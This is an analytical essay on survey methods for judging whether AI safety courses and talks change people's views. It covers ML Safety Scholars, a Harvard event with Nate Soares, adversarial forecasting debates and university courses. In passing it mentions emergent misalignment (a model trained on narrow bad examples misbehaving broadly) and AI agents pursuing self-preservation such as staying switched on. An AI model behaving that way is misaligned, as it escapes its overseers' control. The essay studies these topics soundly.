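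The course demanded far more work than an introductory fellowship. Students had to be free for 30 to 40 hours a week and could earn $4,500 over nine weeks, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. They were scheduled to spend two weeks on basic ML, three on deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) and then three on safety, but Woodside thinks they spent only about two weeks on safety because the deep learning was so hard. The announcement, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, set a deadline of 31 May, when many students already had plans for the summer.

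Before the programme, about 90% of the graduates had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

### A survey that every graduate answered

At the end of the course, the Center asked graduates to complete an anonymous survey and withheld their final stipend until they confirmed on a separate, named form that they had done so. All 63 graduates responded. 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, one said less important, and 18 said neither.

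The 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals survey had a response rate of 49%. If only half of the ML Safety Scholars graduates had replied, all of them from the 44 who make up the published 70%, the share would have been 100%. Paying for completion removed that uncertainty. It may also have made the results less favourable, since unenthusiastic graduates had as much reason to answer as enthusiastic ones.

Payment can also attract careless answers. Five graduates said the stipend was their main reason for taking the course, and the Center suspected 19 students of plagiarising assignments, some of whom may have graduated. But graduates were paid for finishing the survey whatever their answers, and if many had clicked at random, more than one would probably have said that AI safety now seemed less important.

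Because the survey was anonymous, the Center could not compare a graduate's answers with their application or grades, or check a year later whether the people who reported firm career plans had acted on them.

The survey had no baseline and left out the dropouts. The Center could have fixed the first problem by requiring a short survey before the first session, and the second by paying dropouts to answer the final survey. Paying them $50 each would have cost about $2,000, less than 1% of the $330,000 the Center later budgeted for the course.

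### The 41 who dropped out

If *m* is the number of dropouts who also came to see AI safety as more important, the share of everyone who started is:

share = (44 + *m*) / 104

The share of all students, including dropouts, who came to think AI safety more important is 42% if no dropouts did and 82% if all of them did. Even if every dropout had come to think it less important, 44 students would have raised their view of its importance and 42 would have lowered it.

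The true share is probably in the lower half of that range. Four of the dropouts never submitted the first assignment or replied to the staff, so the course is very unlikely to have influenced them. Those who left in the first five weeks missed the main teaching on safety, although they got weekly readings such as Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. If a quarter of the dropouts had come to see the problem as more important, the overall share would be about 52%.

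However, students don't seem to have left because they found the arguments weak. They could give more than one reason: 13 cited personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, 8 found the work harder or more time-consuming than expected, and 8 had plagiarised. Those who wanted to spend their time on other things might have lost interest in AI safety, but many students had assumed that the warning about 30 to 40 hours of work a week was exaggerated.

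Woodside also tested what predicted dropping out. Having already completed an AI safety reading group made no significant difference, which is weak evidence that the course did not mainly lose its less committed students. Gender was the only significant predictor. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The more common 95% interval would run from about 1.7 to 18, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The staff had to guess students' gender because they had no self-reported data for those who left.

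The published percentages imply that about 30 women started and 12 graduated. Roughly 60% of the women dropped out, compared with about 30% of the other students. Women more often left for personal, family or health reasons (20% of women and 9% of men) or after the staff detected plagiarism (17% and 5%). Woodside regrets not following up more with students who were falling behind, especially women, and not making it clearer that they could have extensions.

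The figure of 44 out of 63 therefore mostly describes men's reactions. Woodside found no significant gender difference among graduates in whether the course made AI safety seem more important, but the test included only 12 women and could have missed a large difference.

### Asking people whether they changed

Like EA Cambridge in 2021, the Center asked people whether their views had changed. This lets someone who already rates a problem 10 out of 10 report that it now seems more important, but people often answer such questions badly.

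In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) compared answers to questions of this kind with the results of randomised experiments. In one test, Americans read a short profile of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, which mentioned that a colleague had accused him of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference.

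Other respondents were randomly assigned to read the profile with or without the accusation, then said how likely they were to support him. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably would not have supported him anyway, but it lowered support among Republicans by two points on a seven-point scale. This was roughly the opposite of what the direct question had suggested.

Graham and Coppock attribute much of the error to response substitution, in which people asked how their opinion has changed report their current opinion instead. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the direct question gave an effect in the opposite direction to the experiment's. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms this count.

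A graduate of ML Safety Scholars who had thought for years that AI safety was extremely important could likewise have answered "more important" to express that view. There may have been several such graduates, since 90% were already familiar with AI safety or effective altruism. In Graham and Coppock's surveys, respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to report any change if they could first state their opinion. A reduction of that size would lower the number of graduates who answered "more important" from 44 to about 38. However, the Center also asked graduates how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and anyone who answered that question first had already been able to express an opinion.

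There are two reasons to think response substitution was a smaller problem in the graduate survey. In the political surveys it came mostly from party loyalty, and letting people state their opinion first made little difference among independents. Those respondents had also read only a sentence or two of new information, whereas the graduates had spent weeks on the subject and are more likely to have really changed their minds.

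Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, then asking what it would have been without the new information. This approach gave an effect in the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. It may not work as well for courses, because imagining a whole summer without the course is much harder than imagining not having read one sentence about a politician. Lam and Valencia's graduate students seem to have failed at a similar task.

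Even an accurate measure of the change would not show whether students had good reasons for it. Woodside thinks the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk and would now assign those of the researcher Katja Grace. Students did have to respond critically to the readings, but a reading list that mostly argues for one view is likely to move people towards it. If graduates had also read the best objections, a result of 44 to 1 would be better evidence that the merits of the arguments had persuaded them. The change in their views might also be more likely to last, because they will eventually meet the objections.

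### Careers and poor fit

Woodside concludes from the survey that many graduates were actively trying to work in AI safety and that the course had made them more confident in this choice. Some gave a single answer that covered both those already taking steps towards a career in ML safety and those who thought there was at least a 90% chance that they would do so within a year. This answer shows more commitment than a general intention, but students who had begun taking those steps in the spring, before the course, could also have given it.

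The estimates of existential risk have the same limitation, since some of the graduates who put the risk above 50% had probably held that view before June. Woodside found no significant relationship between putting the risk that high and gender, year of study or region.

The course reduced some students' desire to do AI safety research. Woodside doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because many had enrolled to find out whether the work suited them, and those it didn't suit might contribute in some other way. This is reasonable, since a student who learns in one summer that they dislike ML research avoids spending several years on a PhD and may leave a place for someone better suited.

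If organisers count both a rise and a fall in interest as a success, the course becomes harder to evaluate, because hardly any result could count against it. They could instead look at why students lost interest. A student who found the programming miserable has learned something useful about fit. Another might have done well on every assignment and concluded that the risk was overblown, and organisers could learn something about the arguments from that. The average change in career plans would hide both cases, since a few students becoming much keener could cancel out a few giving up on a career in AI safety.

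First- and second-year undergraduates, who made up half of the graduates, were significantly more likely than older students to say that the course made them think they were a good fit for ML safety research. Students in the United States were less likely to say so than those elsewhere. The first result makes sense because younger students know less about their abilities and so have more to learn from trying the subject. Woodside tested nine survey answers against gender, year and region, which makes at least 27 combinations, so one or two of the significant results could easily be due to chance.

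Some written comments are more informative about what the course caused. One graduate was planning an ML safety reading group at their university and said it would not be happening without the course. Another thought the course had probably advanced their knowledge of AI safety by at least a year.

Woodside called a later survey of what students were doing "the real test" of the programme and planned to run one the following spring. The Center does not appear to have published any results from it.

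### Turning students into research years

In July 2023 the Center published a model that estimates how much research a programme produces for its cost. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the model to ML Safety Scholars, which the Center had discontinued by then, and to three other kinds of student programme.

The model counts quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the ML field who is at peak productivity. The scientist must also be working on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates:

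research years = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *k*(*t*) d*t*

Here *S* reflects the chance of getting various research jobs and how valuable each is, and *A* is ability. The other terms vary over the 60 years after the programme starts: hours of research (*h*), relevance of the topic (*r*), productivity (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance of still being in AI (*k*). The Center calculates this with and without the programme and counts the difference as the programme's benefit.

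It illustrates the method with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who would work from year 2 to year 60, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. Without the programme, they would work on topics irrelevant to safety, which count as zero. The ten students therefore produce 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

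The table shows how the estimate for ML Safety Scholars changes as the Center replaces these simple assumptions with more realistic ones.

| Assumptions added | Research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual budget and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Chances of getting each kind of research job, and its value | 90 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance of research topic | 340 | 1,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discount for later work | 6.4 | 19 |

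The final estimate is about a tenth of a research year per student. Most of the fall in the last row comes from timing, because research in the model loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. A year of research done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD, is worth about a sixth (0.8⁸) of a year done today. The Center reasons that new fields grow quickly, so early work influences many later researchers. It acknowledges that others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI models to study, in which case delay would reduce its value much less.

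ML Safety Scholars compared poorly with other ways of spending the money. The model estimated 140 research years per million dollars for a well-funded student group at a top university, 340 for stipends that let undergraduates do safety research, and 35 for paying a talented PhD student directly. The discount rate has little effect on most of these rankings, because the student programmes all produce researchers at about the same time. The Center says the programme's main weakness was that it changed the relevance of students' later research relatively little, meaning that the staff believed many participants would have done similar work without it.

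This belief was a judgement, as were most of the model's inputs. The Center had a budget and knew roughly how many students it would support, but staff and outside practitioners had to estimate the students' ability, their chances of getting research jobs and the relevance of their work. The model's write-up calls the assumptions "first-pass guesses" and says that most came from "a short moment of thought" and were then adjusted for consistency. The model counts a professor as ten research scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a research scientist. The relevance of different topics is even harder to estimate, and switching between two plausible views of it could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

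Readers questioned several of these numbers. One asked how the staff had estimated that ML Safety Scholars participants were about 0.9 times as able as the average ML researcher. Others could not see how funding one scientist for a year could produce 84 research years. The explanation was that the scientist in the model is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 research years before discounts. One reader then looked at the code, found that the ability settings were all equal to one, and asked where the factor of ten came from.

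Small errors in estimating what students would have done without the course can matter as much as these large multipliers. Suppose 10% of students go on to do safety research after a course and 8% would have done so anyway. If the second figure should have been 9%, the course's benefit halves. One reader asked which of the main inputs came from the staff's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. For ML Safety Scholars, a survey of graduates could help estimate how many went on to safety research, but someone still had to guess how many would have done so without the programme.

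## Estimates of catastrophic risk before and after hearing the arguments

No introductory fellowship appears to have published its students' risk estimates from both before and after the program. The Center for AI Safety asked ML Safety Scholars graduates for their estimates only at the end of the course. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes 61 answers about AGI Safety Fundamentals, but they are about what people planned to do next. In a comment on that analysis, an organiser of the Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety hackathons, mentions surveys of attitudes before and after the first two events and offers to share the results privately.

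The closest published example from a classroom is a 2011 study that does not use probabilities. That spring, Geoff Anders spent three sessions on the dangers of AGI with each of two undergraduate classes and surveyed the students before and after. They came to expect AGI to have a larger and worse impact, a statistically significant change. However, in *AGI threat persuasion study* (2011), Anders describes trying to move students as far as possible towards believing that AGI would soon cause human extinction, by "rational and non-rational methods". The lessons included ominous scenes from *Terminator 2*.

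Commenters on *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* asked for control groups, such as a class taught that aliens were about to invade. If those students had come to fear aliens just as much, the AGI result would reflect Anders's teaching more than the arguments. Another commenter noticed that some tables counted a student's whole final answer as change if the student had missed the first survey. Anders corrected the tables, and the main conclusions stood because they used only students who had answered both surveys.

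### One evening at Harvard

The best-documented measurement of risk estimates comes from a single public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

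*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. The main question was how probable it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the reported averages use the midpoint of each band. A second question was whether respondents agreed with a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

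About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand, 113 answered the one afterwards, and 89 answered both. About 27 answered neither. The table covers the 89 who answered both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean risk estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
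| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median overstates the change because it could only move from one band's midpoint to the next. It moved even though 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys chose the same band each time. Another 29 chose a higher band and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose by 6.4 points. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey did not change their minds, the average rise among all 129 was 4.4 points.

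Kestin and Soares used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ignores people whose estimates did not change, ranks the other changes by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. The ranks of the 35 changes add up to 630, so rises and falls would each total about 315 if they were equally likely, but the falls totaled 73. The test was one-sided, meaning that it could detect only a rise, but this makes little difference here. There were 29 rises and 6 falls, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about once in 8,500 tries.

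The test can't show why people changed their answers. But the event lasted about an hour, so AI news is very unlikely to explain the rise. That explanation is harder to rule out for a course, which lasts longer.

Agreement with the priority statement was high mostly because of who attended, since only about two more people agreed after the event than before it. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that only around 40% of students agreed with the same statement. The risk question came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), where the median AI researcher answered 5%. The original question did not tell respondents to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 60% to the Harvard version and 15% to the original.

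Only 13 of the 89 were students, another 13 were retired, and half worked outside academia. The event is therefore better evidence of how an interested audience reacts to an hour of argument than of how a course affects students.

### Why newcomers moved more

After the event, people also reported how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments. Those who had heard less raised their estimates more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

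| Prior familiarity | People | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The pattern across the other groups is harder to dismiss.

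One possible explanation is regression to the mean. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, so someone who usually says 50% might choose the 20–40% band and return to 50% an hour later. A group with unusually low first answers will therefore tend to rise even if nobody changes their mind. This would matter if newcomers had started lower than everyone else, but Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and first estimates, and first estimates did not significantly predict who moved. Newcomers may also have given less stable answers, but random changes go in both directions. Among the 15 people who had heard a little, nine estimates rose and none fell, which would happen once in 512 tries if rises and falls were equally likely.

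A ceiling effect is also a poor explanation for why experts moved less, because they started at about the same level as newcomers. Experts would have had less room to move if most of them had started near the top, since a person who starts above 95% cannot choose a higher band. A ceiling would also tend to bring the groups closer together as the lower one caught up, but at Harvard the groups moved apart, and newcomers ended with higher estimates than people who knew the subject well. However, the survey included only 89 people, so it could have missed modest differences at the start.

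The familiarity question was asked after the talk, which is a weakness because the talk could have influenced the answers. Someone surprised by several arguments might conclude that they had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing surprising might say "a great deal". This would produce the same pattern even if everyone had arrived equally well informed.

The results could also reflect a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the questioner wants. The audience had just spent an hour with an author whose book title made the preferred answer clear, and newcomers may have been more willing to give it because they had no settled estimate of their own. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, and Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher confidence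 and changed estimates as a sign that beliefs really changed. This is weak evidence, because an hour with a persuasive speaker could temporarily raise both people's risk estimates and their confidence in them.

The simplest explanation is that more of the arguments were new to newcomers. People who had already read them had presumably taken them into account before they arrived. This probably explains some of the 12 points, but the survey can't show how much.

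A second survey a month or two later would help, because people would answer it at home, away from the speaker, after they had had time to think of objections or hear them from friends. If newcomers' estimates had fallen most of the way back, the rise on the night would look more like the result of social pressure or a passing impression. The organisers would also need to survey similar people who had not attended, because AI news could change estimates in the meantime.

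Vael Gates did follow up with participants after interviewing 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, so non-response was not much of a problem. It also tentatively suggests that the interviews had more lasting effects on people who were new to the subject, which would fit the pattern at Harvard. But the researchers were judging their own change. Asking them the same probability question before the interview and at follow-up would have shown how far their beliefs had moved and in which direction.

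### Percentage points and odds

A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both ten points, but the first is a bigger change of mind. This is easier to see in odds. At 10%, the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9, and at 20% they are 1 to 4, so they have been multiplied by 2.25. Going from 50% to 60% takes the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 2, which multiplies them by only 1.5. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds:

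log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, the first move is 0.81 and the second is 0.41. Before rounding, the first is exactly twice the second, because 2.25 is 1.5 squared.

Odds are useful here because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, people who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is multiply their odds by the same factor. The table shows how an argument that multiplies the odds by 2.25 would affect people with different starting estimates.

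| Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

All four people found the argument equally strong, but in a survey that averaged percentage points, it would appear to have barely affected the first. A course that attracts people who start near 50% will therefore show larger gains than one that attracts sceptics, even if the teaching is equally persuasive.

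The Harvard survey's answer bands also distort the size of changes. If people are at the midpoints of their bands, moving from the lowest band to the next multiplies their odds by 5.6 but counted as 10 points. Moving from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band multiplies the odds by only 2.3 but counted as 20 points. A person who went from 0.1% to 4% would have multiplied their odds by about 40, but the survey would have recorded no change because both estimates fall in the lowest band.

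Percentage points are still the better measure for some purposes, such as deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because a rise in risk from 10% to 20% adds as much expected loss as a rise from 50% to 60%. Log-odds are better for measuring how much an argument changed people's minds. Readers can calculate both if organisers publish each student's answers from before and after hearing the arguments.

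### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and found that those who knew more about AI safety were more worried on average. This is what we would expect if learning about AI safety makes people more worried. Field asked the experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea at least fairly well.

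The experts who were least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. For example, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew more about it. The relationship was fairly weak overall. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

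Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of some experts, but the survey results would look much the same if scepticism were what kept people from reading the literature. Researchers who already think advanced AI could be catastrophic have a good reason to read about instrumental convergence, while those who quickly dismiss the idea will probably never come across the term.

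Recruitment could also explain much of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, and they were about 1.5 standard deviations less likely than other respondents to think the risks overstated. Although they made up only 9% of respondents, if they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, these two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19. Only one in ten of the experts Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

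Other surveys have the same ambiguity. Hirabayashi and colleagues found that Harvard undergraduates who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that extinction risk should be a global priority. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already thought AI was important may have been more likely to take it. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* likewise reports that researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more worried about it.

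Before Soares's talk, however, the audience's familiarity and risk estimates were unrelated. Self-selection could also explain this. People who have never heard the arguments and are not worried about AI rarely attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than newcomers in general.

### Randomised tests with short texts

Random assignment can separate learning from self-selection. Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, a comparison text, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and experts who read the comparison text responded similarly to those who read the most dramatic warning. Only 87 people got past this part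 of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did find an effect in a much larger test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which included three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 and was no longer significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

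Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so self-selection can't explain these results. Demand effects still could, because people who have just read five headlines about AI destroying humanity can guess the purpose of the next question. Participants also answered immediately after reading, so the duration of the effect is unknown.

Katja Grace, a co-author of the 2024 survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young informally polled the American public about AI risk. As Grace describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, they asked people to estimate the risk as a probability, showed them one of eleven arguments and asked again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

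One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People found it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising estimates. In an earlier round, when the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. People who chose their answers from buttons gave lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because the buttons included "under 1%". The lowest option at Harvard was "under 5%", which may have made very low estimates seem less normal there.

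Asking people directly whether they have changed gives a very different result. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Grace's poll used different materials and different people, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But the gap between 79% and 20% fits Graham and Coppock's finding that direct questions about change are unreliable.

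### Two months of argument

Short texts might be too short to change people's estimates of risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate that the Forecasting Research Institute held in April and May 2023 between 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. An adversarial collaboration is joint research by people on opposite sides of a dispute. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and two experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested them.

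The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, compared with 25 to 40 hours for BlueDot's courses. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as far in log-odds (0.29 against 0.18). Both changes are small compared with the gap between the groups, and the arguments may not have caused them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

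An earlier and longer exercise had a similar result. In a forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

These 22 people were probably much harder to persuade than students are. The institute chose them because they disagreed, and many had thought about the question for years or had a reputation for good judgement to protect. A student who has never considered the subject may have no fixed estimate. Still, the results make it unlikely that everyone who studies the arguments for long enough will come to share the organisers' estimate.

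### Higher estimates and better understanding

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they were not still disagreeing because they didn't know the other side's case. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

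A student could understand the case for AI risk very well and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% after a course, and a charming facilitator could lead another student to put it at 60%. An increase in students' estimates is an improvement only if the new estimates are closer to the truth, which nobody can check yet.

A single probability estimate also doesn't show how much a student doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, gives the example of a die where one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind and recommends reporting both ends of the range. A student whose range narrowed from 1–80% to 5–30% during a course would have learned a good deal, but a survey that recorded only one number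 might show a fall or no change.

In spring 2025 Helen Choi, at the University of Southern California, described an assignment called *What's your p(doom)?*, in which students calculate a probability of doom from AI and justify it. Its definition of doom includes social or economic collapse, so the results would not be comparable with the Harvard estimates. But if students did such an assignment in the first and last weeks of a course, a marker who did not know which version came first could judge whether the reasoning had improved. Organisers could also use the Forecasting Research Institute's check, by asking students to summarise the view they reject and having someone who holds that view grade the summary.

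## End-of-term surveys in university courses taken for credit

Lecturers who teach AI safety for credit can require students to complete a survey by making it count towards their marks. Grades also give students a reason to stay until the end of term, so a survey in the last week should miss fewer of those who have lost interest. But the surveys these courses have published mostly ask whether students enjoyed the course and felt they had learned something.

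### Harvard's CS 2881R

The most complete results come from CS 2881R, which Boaz Barak taught at Harvard in autumn 2025. The class met weekly for three hours and covered technical safety research as well as the economic and military effects of AI. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak says he works part time on OpenAI's alignment team, which he considers a potential conflict of interest.

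Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in a form to express interest and about 70 took the course. Around half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students. Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" a month before the first lecture. The task was to replicate a version of emergent misalignment, a result in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves in unrelated ways. The *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) says that submitting the homework did not guarantee a place. Staff chose students by homework score, background and interest in the subject.

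Everyone who got in through this process had therefore run an AI safety experiment over the summer. Harvard did not publish a survey from the first day of term, and even that would have come too late to measure any effect of the experiments on students' views.

In the official evaluation of Harvard (2025), 44 of 65 students responded. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it a mean of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average, and several complained that staff announced projects late and spread information across too many websites.

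A high rating is weak evidence that a course changed anyone's plans. One student praised the speakers, readings and snacks, and recommended the course to anyone interested in AI safety. The same student was "not extremely scared" about AI and said the course had not completely changed their research interests.

Harvard also asked directly whether the course had affected students' plans for future study or work.

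| Effect on plans | Students |
|---|---|
| Very much so | 9 |
| Quite a bit | 9 |
| Moderately | 8 |
| Somewhat | 5 |
| Not at all | 1 |

These 32 respondents made up 49% of the class. Eighteen of them chose one of the top two answers, which is 56% of respondents and 28% of the class.

Students could have answered "very much so" whether the course had drawn them towards safety research or put them off it. The written comments suggest that more students moved towards the field than away from it. One had a stronger desire to work in AI safety research, and another had found a new research direction. However, the first already wanted to do such work, so "very much so" might mean that the course confirmed a plan rather than changed it.

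Students say similar things about courses unrelated to safety. In *Which course?* (2026), 19 of 26 students in a university course on discourse and text generation answered a survey, and 75% of those who answered said the course had made them want to explore new career paths or fields. At Harvard, before Barak's course existed, about 55% of students in the 2024 *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* said that generative AI had changed how they thought about their future careers.

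### Comments on beliefs

The Harvard evaluation included a question on whether the course had changed students' views on AI or AI safety, including "its importance, future, or likelihood to end up well". Thirteen students wrote an answer. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it soon. Another had come to appreciate how hard and critical aligning AI was, and saw research in the field as more achievable than they had before.

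Four students said the course had barely changed their overall view or had confirmed it. One of the four took some risks of misalignment more seriously, but still thought that AI was a normal technology for now and that the likely harms were job losses, scams and cyberattacks. Another student's attitude became more moderate, and they wanted neither to demonise AI nor to follow it blindly. In answer to a different question, a student wrote that they had learned not to fear AI's rapid growth and to approach it with "cautious optimism".

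Most of the other comments were about the field. A student who had been committed to interpretability now saw other ways to make AI safe, and one who studied AI capabilities had become convinced that safety research was relevant to that work. Nobody put a probability on the risk from AI, so the comments can't show whether the class as a whole became more or less worried.

The teaching staff also sent out their own anonymous form, which 21 of 69 students completed. According to Rinberg's summary, many students had a more detailed view of risks and timelines and could better distinguish speculative worries from concrete technical problems. Some said they felt better informed but had not radically changed their overall stance. Interest in safety research increased particularly among students earlier in their studies, while for others the course confirmed an interest they already had.

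Rinberg produced this summary by running the answers through ChatGPT and making very few changes, and he published no counts. With 21 answers, "many" could mean eight people or 18, and the remark about students at an earlier stage could be based on two or three. That remark is consistent with a similar difference between younger and older students in the ML Safety Scholars survey. Two people could have read the 21 answers in under an hour and counted how many students reported each kind of change.

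Some students wanted more opportunity to disagree. One wrote that the course took the AI industry's safety work "as gospel", and that posting recordings of nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Most students seem not to have shared these concerns, since 29 of the 31 who answered said their classmates listened with open minds. Barak had invited speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several non-profits as well as OpenAI. But nearly all the technical speakers worked on AI safety or security, and people who think the whole field is mistaken would have tested the students' new views harder.

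### Self-rated understanding

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week AI safety course at a private science and engineering university in Japan. It was a graduate elective, also open to exchange students, and 35 people enrolled in 2024. Many had used AI tools heavily but knew little about safety. The course had no coding labs. Students learned the basics of machine learning, discussed how AI systems fail, and, in groups of five or six, planned how they would test a system for risks.

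At the end of the course, the university sent students a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire, and 19 answered. Three questions were about how far they had achieved the course's aims, and two were about their satisfaction and how actively they had taken part.

| Aim | Sufficiently achieved | Somewhat achieved | Neutral | Not at all achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning fundamentals | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
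| Range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ethics and safety reasoning | 11 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

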